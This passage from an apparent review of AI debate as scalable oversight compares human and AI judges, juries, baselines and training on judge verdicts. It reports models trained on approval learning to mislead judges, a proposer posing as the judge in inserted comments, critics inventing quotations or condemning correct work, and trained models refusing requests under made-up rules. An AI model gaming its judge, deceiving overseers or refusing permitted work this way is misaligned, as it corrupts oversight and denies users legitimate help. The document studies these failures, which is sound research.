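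The paper's title says that people correct their judgments through debate and weaker AI models don't. That claim is about improvement, but a principal choosing a judge also cares about final accuracy. Every model in the table except Gemma finished more than 20 percentage points above the 57.6% that people reached. The larger models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so the debate gave them little new information.

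That advantage would disappear on questions whose answers are not in any training data. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a science-fiction story hidden from the judges, and people judged more accurately than AI models under every protocol. AI judges have improved a great deal since then, but the contrast supports Carro and colleagues' explanation that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests a related condition, that the critic must know more than the judge.

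To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues also told AI judges what to believe about each topic, giving half of them a true belief and half a false one. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%, but made no significant difference to the accuracy of the other three large models. Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate when its assigned belief was true and less accurate when it was false, so the debates seem to have strengthened that belief. It is hard to say how much this resembles a person's stubbornness, because the models had instructions both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if they heard strong reasons, and a model may have obeyed one instruction more than the other.

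Rahman and colleagues found that assigned personalities made an AI judge more accurate. They gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. When the debaters knew these details, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% without a personality and 70.1% for the people it imitated. The two studies used different questions and instructions, so a principal can't assume that giving a judge a point of view will help or hurt.

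A principal can test whether an AI judge responds to the case or to the advocate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measures how far an advocate's quality changes the judge's decision in legal disputes. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?*, the researchers randomly choose which advocate argues each side and repeat this 24,000 times. Each advocate argues both good and bad cases, so if a judge still prefers one advocate, the preference must come from how that advocate argues. A good judge should be somewhat open to persuasion, though, since a better advocate may point out something true that a worse one missed.

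### Voting and discussion

Taking a majority vote among several judges can remove some of these errors. If three judges each have a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 65% of the time. With seven such judges, it is right about 71% of the time. But if each of the seven has only a 40% chance of being right, voting makes the result less accurate, and the majority is right only about 29% of the time.

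Both effects may be at work in Carro and colleagues' results for people. They calculated how groups would have voted, using answers people had given separately. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to more confident people, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both rises were statistically significant, and 65.3% was the highest accuracy people reached under any of the study's methods.

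Most of that rise comes from the debate, not the voting. After the debate, the people who voted were already right 61.3% of the time individually. Simple voting added about one point and weighted voting about four. That is roughly what one would expect, since a majority of three independent judges with this accuracy would be right 67% of the time. Weighting by confidence makes sense here because confident people were more often right. Those who said they were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time. However, it would work poorly for judges like Recchia and colleagues' participants, who also grew more confident in wrong answers.

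Discussing the debate before giving a final answer did not make people more accurate. In groups of two to four people with a neutral coordinator, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. In Buenos Aires, by contrast, small groups had improved on their members' separate estimates. This may be because the people in Buenos Aires had heard no arguments before they talked, whereas here the two AI debaters had already presented both sides.

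Panels of AI judges gained even less. Carro and colleagues built panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and told each copy what to believe, so that a majority of one held the true belief in half the panels and the false belief in the other half. Voting panels of three were right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after it, not a significant change. Panels of seven did no better. The design makes a large gain unlikely, because about half the panels start with a wrong majority, and voting can correct that only if the debate changes a judge's vote.

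When the copies on a panel had to reach a consensus through discussion, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority mostly gave way to the majority, whether or not the majority was right. In panels of three without a consensus rule, outnumbered judges who were right gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those who were wrong accepted it only 17.7% of the time.

Panels made up of different models did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, but did not help panels of seven identical copies. In the mixed panels, outnumbered judges changed their minds more often when they were wrong than when they were right. Carro and colleagues also gave the judges in these panels different ages, backgrounds and other personal details, so it isn't clear whether the mix of models or the mix of personalities caused the improvement.

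### Errors that judges share

Voting corrects most of the errors that judges make independently, but not the errors they share. Suppose seven judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time. Now suppose all seven are wrong on the same 15% of questions, because they learned the same false fact, and make their other errors independently. Each is still right 80% of the time, but the majority can't be right more than 85% of the time, however many similar judges the principal adds.

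The earlier discount for experts who share evidence also applies to judges, where *ρ* is now the correlation between any two judges' errors. If that correlation is 0.2, ten judges are worth about 3.6 independent ones, and a panel of any size is worth no more than five.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that a panel of ten open-weight models acting as judges is worth only 3.51 independent judges, so a unanimous verdict from all ten is much weaker evidence than it seems. Choosing models from different families, changing the style of the instructions or training with a different random seed did not eliminate the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), panels did not meaningfully outperform their best single member, and adding judges beyond the fifth brought almost no improvement. Weighting the votes more cleverly can't fix this, because the missing information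 isn't in any of the votes.

Sometimes a single judge also leaves a jury little to correct. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models that had to say whether a student's answer was correct, given the reference solution. The best judge was right 89.55% of the time, and juries of three added only 0.06 percentage points. Having the judges criticise one another's verdicts lowered accuracy in every configuration tested. A jury triples the cost of each verdict, so a principal would do better to pay for one good judge for such tasks.

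The theoretical case for juries depends less on average accuracy than on which errors a dishonest debater can exploit. Carro and colleagues describe an argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and that a varied jury might reduce the risk. The risk is greatest in debates that narrow a dispute to a single claim. If a liar can steer the debate to any of 1,000 claims and the judge is wrong about ten of them, the liar can win every time by choosing one of those ten, even though the judge is 99% accurate on average.

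If three judges replace the one, and each is wrong about ten claims but their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least two are wrong about a given claim is about 0.03%. On average, that leaves the liar only 0.3 of the 1,000 claims to use. Average accuracy rises by less than one percentage point, but in most cases the liar no longer has a winning claim. If all three judges are wrong about the same ten claims, the jury offers no protection.

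As with peer prediction, a principal should look for jurors whose mistakes differ on questions with known answers. People and AI models may make different mistakes, which is a reason to combine them. Carro and colleagues tried this by having one person discuss each debate with two AI models. The person's accuracy rose from 54.3% after the debate to 57.1% after the discussion, but the gain was not significant. They did not test votes by panels of different models, and their debaters argued for fixed statements instead of searching for claims that the jury would get wrong. The protection that varied juries should offer against a dishonest debater therefore remains untested.

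## Testing whether the exchange improves the judge's verdicts

A principal who has chosen a judge still has to find out whether the speakers' arguments improve its verdicts. As with experts' reasons, the basic test is to compare verdicts with and without the arguments on questions with known answers. The result depends heavily on what the judge gets instead of the arguments.

### Four conditions to compare

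Suppose a strong model writes a computer program and a weaker model has to judge whether it works. A fair test runs the same judge on the same problems under four conditions:

1. The judge sees only the problem and tries to solve it.
2. The judge also sees the program.
3. The judge sees the program and hears a speaker defend it.
4. The judge also hears a second speaker, who looks for errors.

Each condition adds one thing to the one before, so the principal can see how much each addition helps. An experiment that compares only the last two, consultancy and debate, may show that the judge does better with debate, even though the judge would have done just as well with the program and no arguments.

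Debate can also beat consultancy because the judge hears both sides, whether or not the speakers answer each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes a control in which two consultants defend opposite answers without replying to each other. On harder questions, the judge was right 56.7% of the time with one consultant, 62.0% with two and 65.7% with a debate. So 5.3 of the nine points came from hearing both sides and 3.7 from the exchange. On easier questions the figures were 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%, so the exchange added only 0.3 points.

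### How the consultant can flatter debate

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that in the experiments where debate outperformed consultancy, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, which introduced this baseline, presents it as a worst case of training on human ratings, where a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is. The even split also stops the judge from guessing which answer is more likely before hearing the arguments. But most models are right more than half the time when they can choose which answer to defend, so this consultant misleads the judge more often than a real one would.

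*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) considers letting the speaker choose which answer to defend. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared this arrangement with a debate in which one speaker chooses a side and the other has to oppose it. On questions about an article that the judge couldn't see, the speaker, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the right answer 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate with the lone speaker than with the debate.

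This baseline has the opposite fault, because it rewards a judge for being gullible. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge who believes whatever the speaker says. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be right equally often. But the judge would provide no oversight, because it would also believe a model that lied.

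They propose measuring what the speaker gains by being honest. Let *p*<sub>true</sub> be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after a speaker has argued for it, and *p*<sub>false</sub> the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after a speaker has argued for that one. The *agent score difference* is

$$\ln p_{\text{true}} - \ln p_{\text{false}}.$$

If the judge ends up 80% convinced by an honest speaker and 60% convinced by a liar, the difference in log probability is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to one, because they come from separate conversations. They do add up to one in a debate between identical speakers who write at the same time, because the judge reads the same exchange whichever speaker is being tested. The table compares three imaginary judges.

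| Judge | *p*<sub>true</sub> | *p*<sub>false</sub> | Average belief in the truth, speaker honest half the time | Same, speaker honest 90% of the time | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes any speaker | 100% | 100% | 50% | 90% | 0 |
| Questions one speaker | 80% | 60% | 60% | 76% | 0.29 |
| Hears a debate | 75% | 25% | 75% | 75% | 1.10 |

Debate ranks first on accuracy if the speaker is honest half the time and last if the speaker is honest 90% of the time, even though the judges and the score difference are the same in both cases. Someone who only wants good answers from a model that is already honest may still care more about accuracy. A developer who plans to reward the model for convincing the judge should look at the score difference, because it shows which behaviour the reward favours.

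Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They replaced the logarithm with Brier's rule, which puts the difference on a scale from −2 to 2. Debate scored about 1.4, and a judge who heard nobody scored 1.24. That gap is roughly equivalent to raising the judge's average belief in the truth from 81% to 85%. A single speech with no questions scored 1.23, while consultancy, in which the judge could ask questions, scored only 0.28 to 0.37. Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. But the consultants' instructions also differed, telling them that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, which may explain part of the drop.

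The measure also depends on how well a model lies when told to. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, people questioning GPT-4 were right 74% of the time when it defended the right answer and 87% when it defended the wrong one, because its lies were clumsy. Almost any scheme would appear to reward honesty if it were tested on a model that lies this badly.

### When only the speakers have read the text

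Most of the early experiments used questions that few people could answer without carefully reading a long story, usually science fiction. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. Some also saw short excerpts that a writer had picked to support each of two answers, and some saw both the excerpts and the writers' arguments. The excerpts made the workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

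One possible reason was that the writers hadn't answered each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They selected 16 good judges and allowed them five minutes per judgment. Judges answered 72.2% of the questions correctly with the arguments and counter-arguments and 74.8% with only the story and the excerpts, a difference that was not statistically significant.

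Later experiments hid the story from the judge completely. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the speakers, mostly members of New York University's debating team, could show the judge short quotations that software marked as genuine. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used GPT-4 Turbo as the speaker, with a similar tool for checking quotations. In both, the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time.

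| Speakers | Judges | No speaker | One speaker | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Three of the four comparisons clearly favour debate. In the other, GPT-4 was bad at debating as well as at lying. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human speakers, and often reused quotations.

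The 2023 experiment also tested whether the exchanges helped judges enough to justify the time they took. Its scoring rule deducted points for each further round, and a judge who answered 50% at the start and stopped scored −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, but judges in the other three arrangements averaged between −1.16 and −1.24, so they would have scored better by answering 50% and stopping at the start. The comparison between debate and consultancy is imperfect because the researchers added consultancy partway through the project and the participants changed over time.

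In the 2024 experiment, judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. Judges were at least 75% confident in their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. A principal who can leave the other questions open may find this more useful than a higher average accuracy across all questions.

### When nothing is hidden from the judge

An AI system may have no more information about a program than its judge does, but be better at working out whether the program runs correctly. To test such cases, Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine sets. For three sets, only the speakers could read the article containing the answer. For the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and questions about pictures, the judge saw everything the speakers saw.

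Debate beat randomly assigned consultancy on every kind of question. When the article was hidden from them, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than alone. But every judge did even better when it could read the article.

On the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate significantly improved the verdicts of only one of the four judges, GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037). Gemini 1.0 Pro did not improve significantly. The small model Gemma 7B did better without the debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues had hoped debate would clearly beat the judge alone, and report that it didn't. They suggest that the judges had been trained mainly to answer questions directly and had little practice in judging debates. All four models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current model would judge.

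The contrast arises because how arguments can help a judge depends on whether the judge can see the evidence. If the judge can't see it, a speaker can win by quoting a passage that the opponent left out, and the judge hardly has to reason. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after human consultancies in the 2023 experiment, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence, which an opponent would have quoted. If the judge can already see everything, a speaker can only point to the step that is wrong, and the judge still has to check it.

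So the story experiments are a good guide for an auditor who can't read all of a company's files, provided that the quotations are genuine. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* warns that without a way to verify quotations, a dishonest speaker could invent another story. The experiments are a poor guide for someone who has the whole proof or program but can't follow it. When the evidence is short enough for the judge to read, the principal should give it to the judge before paying anyone to argue about it.

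### Five pairs of models on code and logic puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, returns to the case where nothing is hidden and uses a fairer baseline. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy, the critic, reads it and decides whether to agree. A weaker model from the same developer then judges whether the solution is right. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend an answer it would otherwise reject. In the consultancy baseline, the same proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

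The tasks were 976 programming problems, with hidden tests to check the solutions, and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids and applying it to a new one. The judges' score was macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones. A judge that approved everything the Claude pair's proposer wrote would be right 60.8% of the time but score only 0.378, because it would never catch a wrong solution.

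Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an update from June 2026, give the scores for all four formats.

| Speakers and judge | Task | Solution only | One speaker | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
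| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

For the first three pairs, debate beat the single speaker by 14 to 16 points, though a different prompt cut the first pair's gain to 7. For the other two, it made no significant difference. Most of the benefit came from approving fewer wrong solutions. In the first three pairs, the share of verdicts that approved a wrong solution fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share that rejected a right one barely changed. Reducing wrongful approvals is the more useful improvement if the verdicts serve as rewards, because approving a wrong solution trains the model to produce more like it.

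A single critique provided nearly all the benefit of the full debate. In the successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict after one critique as after the full debate in 94 to 99% of cases. With the Gemini models, the version with one critique cost about 13 cents per puzzle and the full debate about 49 cents, not counting the original solution.

A second independent consultant did not help the judge as the critic did. On code, it made no significant difference to the larger Qwen judge's verdicts and made the smaller judge's verdicts worse.

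### What separated the successful pairs

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, whereas in the other two the critic and judge were about equally good. In all five pairs the strong model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone wasn't enough for improvement.

The successful judges also checked what the critic said. In one programming problem, the program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total for the sizes of its branches, or report that no such tree exists. The smallest possible total for *n* nodes is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program ruled out only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the Qwen judge worked through the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the wrong limit, the judge made up a new case with three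 nodes and a total of three, saw that the program built a tree whose total was five, and rejected it.

The judge gpt-oss-20B had a similar chance to catch an error but missed it. A program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1, and the critic named that input. The judge wrote out a table that wrongly showed the program handling zero as a special case, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

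An AI model's review of the transcripts suggests that this was typical. In the successful pairs, judges did some checking of their own in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after a debate. Having a critic made gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B check less often. The figure fell from 82% with one speaker to 31% with a debate for gpt-oss-20B, and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. Nobody checked the AI reviewer's labels against a person's, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the fall for gpt-oss-20B is too large to dismiss.

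Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Even if the critic's advantage had nothing to do with success, there would be a one in ten chance that the three pairs that improved were also the three with the largest advantage. In every pair, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone.

### How firm the gains are

The baseline affected this experiment too. The original prompt told judges to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to look for a failing case. With a simpler prompt, the first Qwen judge's score rose from 0.692 to 0.774 in consultancy, where it heard one speaker, but only from 0.833 to 0.847 in debate. About half of debate's original 14-point gain over consultancy had come from a prompt that made the judge worse at consultancy. With the larger Qwen model as judge, the gain was 3.3 points under the original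 prompt and 1.9 points under the simpler one, which was no longer significant. The debate score stayed close to 0.84 throughout.

A reader of the June update objected that macro-F1 might be higher for debate only because consultancy makes judges say yes more often. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points, in the three successful pairs. They calculated that the difference in how often judges said yes would explain only about one of the 14 points for the first pair.

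The update adds competition mathematics and reports that debate helps in five of eight combinations of models and subject. That count compares debate with a speaker who defends the solution. In mathematics, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.682 with such a speaker and 0.746 with a debate, but 0.750 when it saw the solution and no arguments. The speaker's defence lowered the score, and debate did no better than the solution alone. Compared with the solution alone, debate clearly helps in four of the eight combinations.

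It is also unclear how much the judge contributes. In the successful pairs, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own score, so a principal who relied on the critic alone would have done about as well. Elasky and colleagues now think that much of the time judges are probably accepting what the critic says without checking it, which seems at odds with the high rates of checking in the May paper. With the larger pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall on code (the share of cases it identifies correctly) was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. The critic probably made its mistakes on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop.

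A judge can safely follow a good critic as long as the critic is honest, and this experiment gave the critic no reason to lie. The same reader called the arrangement a grader with extra scaffolding, not an adversarial debate. The experiment shows that a weak judge can use honest criticism. It doesn't test whether the judge would resist a critic that benefits from misleading it, which is the harder question and the one debate was meant to answer.

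### Checks to run before relying on a debate

A principal can run most of these checks in a few days, using a sample of the intended questions with known answers.

1. Check the answer key. In BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks, an AI review found faults in 646. One task asked for a series of dates that included both ends of a range, but its test expected nine entries for 1 to 10 January. A critic who predicts correctly that a sound program will fail such a test makes debate look worse than it is.
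2. Score the judge alone, with the answer only, with one speaker who chose the answer, with one critique and with a full debate. Use the same questions each time, and try more than one prompt for each format.
3. Score the critic's own verdicts. If the critic is no better than the judge with the answer only, a debate is unlikely to help. If the judge merely matches the critic, it adds nothing while the critic is honest.
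4. Use enough questions. With nearly 1,000 programming problems, the May experiment could reliably detect differences of only about 3 to 5 points.
5. Count wrong answers approved and right answers rejected separately, since a scheme can reduce one by increasing the other.
6. Tell the speaker to defend the true answer in one run and the false answer in another, and calculate the score difference. Look at the worst questions as well as the average, because one successful lie can matter more than many small gains.
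7. Tell the critic to attack sound answers and approve bad ones, and see how often the judge notices.
8. Read some of the verdicts to see whether the judge tested the disputed claim or only summarised what each side said. A judge that summarises needs replacing, or at least a prompt that makes it name the check that would settle the dispute.
9. Add further rounds only if they improve on a single critique.

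If people are to be the judges, they should take the same tests, with some slanted arguments included, because their biases differ from a model's. The checks also need repeating after any change to the models or the type of question, and during training, when the speakers start to adapt to the judge.

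## Training models on the judge's verdicts

A test with fixed models shows how well a judge handles the arguments those models happen to make. Training is a harder test, because it pushes models toward whatever the judge rewards. Even a small run of 100 steps, with 512 debates in each, contains more than 50,000 debates. If a trick that fools the judge turns up once in a thousand debates, the run will contain about 50 examples, and each success makes the model more likely to use the trick again.

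What a proposer learns depends more on the judge's *discrimination*, the difference between its approval rates for right and wrong answers, than on how often the judge is right. Training algorithms often compare several answers to the same question and reinforce those that score above average. Suppose approval scores 1 and rejection 0, and a judge approves 95% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. Right answers then score 0.30 higher on average, so they become more common. A harsher judge that approves 35% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones gives right answers the same advantage. But if the proposer finds a way to get the first judge to approve 95% of its wrong answers, the advantage disappears and training no longer favours right answers.

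### Training one speaker to please the judge

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed how training on a judge's verdicts goes wrong when people are the judges. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training models on approval. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, rewarding both with automatic stand-ins for human approval. For programs, the stand-in was passing the two simplest tests, because people who check programs tend to write only two or three simple tests.

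People then judged the models' work, with three minutes for each answer or ten for each program. Their approval rate was 6 to 14 percentage points higher after training than before, but the share of work that was correct barely rose. Approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for one version of the question-answering model, and approval of wrong programs rose by 18.3 points. The question-answering model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model wrote less readable programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. Both models are old and the judges had little time, but nobody had set out to make the models deceptive.

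AI judges have the same weakness. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to produce more of the answers it approved. Zhou kept the model from reasoning at length, so it got most of the problems wrong.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 20.9% | 20.2% |
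| Answers the judge approved | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Wrong answers the judge approved | 65% | 91% |

The judge approved about 96% of right answers throughout, so its discrimination fell from 31 percentage points to 6. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and changed nothing else, the approval rate did not inflate, and accuracy rose by three points. The damage is smaller when the model makes fewer mistakes, because approval can't exceed accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers. On a test where the model could reason at length and got 84% of the problems right, approval exceeded accuracy by only about nine points.

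The new errors also fooled judges that were not used in the training. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge approved 57% of the wrong answers before training and 77% after it. Zhou also tried a panel of three judges from different developers that approved an answer only if all three agreed. When Zhou used the panel's verdicts as the reward, the share of wrong answers the panel approved rose from 41% to 73%. A varied panel may still help in a debate, where a critic can point out the error, but it gave little protection against a single speaker trained to win its approval.

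The judge approved 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when made to write down its own answer before using the proposed one. It could solve 93% of these problems alone, but seeing a proposed answer had kept it from using that ability. On programming problems, the same rule helped larger judges but made the smallest one worse, because most of the programs it wrote were wrong. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own can't reward a right answer it would have missed. The rule therefore helps least where the model knows more than the judge, which is the case scalable oversight is meant for.

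Many tasks have no single right answer, so the only check on an AI judge may be another AI judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models on the verdicts of small judges and had a larger model score the results. When the small judges did not reason before scoring, the reward kept rising while the larger model's scores began to fall. When they did reason, the larger model's scores rose too, but the trained models had learned to refuse requests and justify the refusals with made-up rules, which earned high scores from the larger model as well as the small judges. One of the trained models, with 8 billion parameters, won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a popular benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

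### Google DeepMind's experiment with a critic

An early result suggested that training in debate might turn out differently. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, debaters trained to beat copies of themselves raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, although nobody rewarded them for doing so. Training consultants to be more persuasive didn't change it. But the debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether training on debates leads a model to give better answers.

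*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, tests exactly that. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that never changed. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems alone. The model started slightly below that and soon overtook it. Each debate went as follows:

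1. The proposer writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic, played by the same model, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and gives eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer is right.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight favour the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

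The researchers compared this with training a proposer without a critic, and with training on the true answers. Otherwise they used the true answers only to measure results.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, one speaker | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% | Held steady |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first row and the last, but this is only 2.1 percentage points, and the last row comes from a single run. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, though they concede that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

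They consider the last column more important because a developer who lacks the true answers can't see when accuracy peaks, and so can't know when to stop training. If accuracy stays near its peak as training continues, the developer doesn't need to know when the peak occurs.

Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and mostly repeated the proposer's steps. With a critic, the proposer did not learn to do this, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

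Part of the stability may come from slower training. To keep the two roles in balance, the researchers cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) to a quarter and used only half of each batch of examples to train the proposer. The proposer therefore learned more slowly than the lone speaker, and may also have been slower to learn to exploit the judge. Slow learning alone wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak. Training a lone speaker at the lower rate for longer would show how much of the stability is due to the critic.

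Other simple remedies did not work. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the proposer learned to exploit the judge faster. When the proposer had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell more steeply. In early trials, adding a critic that was not trained alongside the proposer gave no improvement over the proposer alone.

The experiment also suggests why tricks spread so easily. Training on true answers raised rewards much more on the training problems than on new ones, whereas training with an AI judge raised them by similar amounts on both. The researchers attribute this to the judge having much the same weaknesses on every problem, while a piece of mathematics helps with only some. If so, a model could learn a trick from a few problems where it works and then use it everywhere.

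### Word limits and the last word

These results depended on keeping the critiques short. In early trials without a limit, critiques grew much longer, their length swayed the judge, and the critic won on almost every problem. According to the researchers' summary, the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. When the critic always wins, the judge's discrimination is zero, because the proposer gets the same reward for right and wrong answers. The researchers now think that a critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it. They limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over, but let the critic reason privately at any length. At 150 words, the critic already used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated, though the proposer's accuracy held up.

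Some errors take more than the allowed 150 words to explain. If the critic can't explain a subtle flaw within that limit, the judge may approve the flawed solution, and training will reinforce it.

The critic also has the advantage of speaking last. It can fit its attack to a solution it has already read, while the proposer has to write a solution that will withstand any attack. Giving the proposer a rebuttal reduces this advantage. With the standard judge, a rebuttal made no difference because the judge was already doing well without it. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. Without a critic, the proposer quickly learned to exploit this judge, and its accuracy fell. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. With both, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been with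 the standard judge and no rebuttal.

However, the arguments in those debates were poor. With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. The proposer replied in capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics after hearing a rebuttal, perhaps because it had heard two conflicting accounts.

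The researchers also told a proposer to give wrong answers. Its accuracy was low at first, and it once wrote that it was "supposed to give a wrong answer". Training overrode the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as without it. This is a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to change than one following an instruction. Training also overrode an instruction to behave well. One version of the critic's prompt told it to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it received no reward for agreeing.

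### When the judge starts rejecting correct work

Another team trained models by debate in 2026 and found that the critic came to dominate. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters was both proposer and critic, and Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The problems were the harder ones from a well-known collection of competition mathematics. The critic spoke once in one version and, in another, spoke again after the proposer's rebuttal. In both versions, the accuracy of the proposals rose to a level between that of a lone speaker and that of a model trained on true answers. These results come from a single random seed, and the team had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the lone speaker's.

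In the longer version, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 steps, mainly because the judge was rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, for example as falling short of a complete proof, without identifying a real error. It also learned to call a solution correct in its first critique and then denounce it in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. When the team used the debaters' Qwen model as the judge instead of Llama, the verdicts worsened in the same way, but more slowly and by less.

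The proposals probably kept improving because even this harsh judge was still likelier to approve a correct solution than a wrong one.

The two experiments were similar in outline but differed in several details that could affect the critic.

| | Google DeepMind | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Longest critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or over 500 words |
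| Private reasoning | Long | At most 768 tokens |
| What the judge decides | Whether the final answer is right | Whether the proposal is valid |
| Room to improve at the start | Considerable | Little |
| Proposals | More accurate than a lone speaker's | More accurate than a lone speaker's with the weaker judge |
| Judge's verdicts | Stayed about as accurate | Became less accurate |

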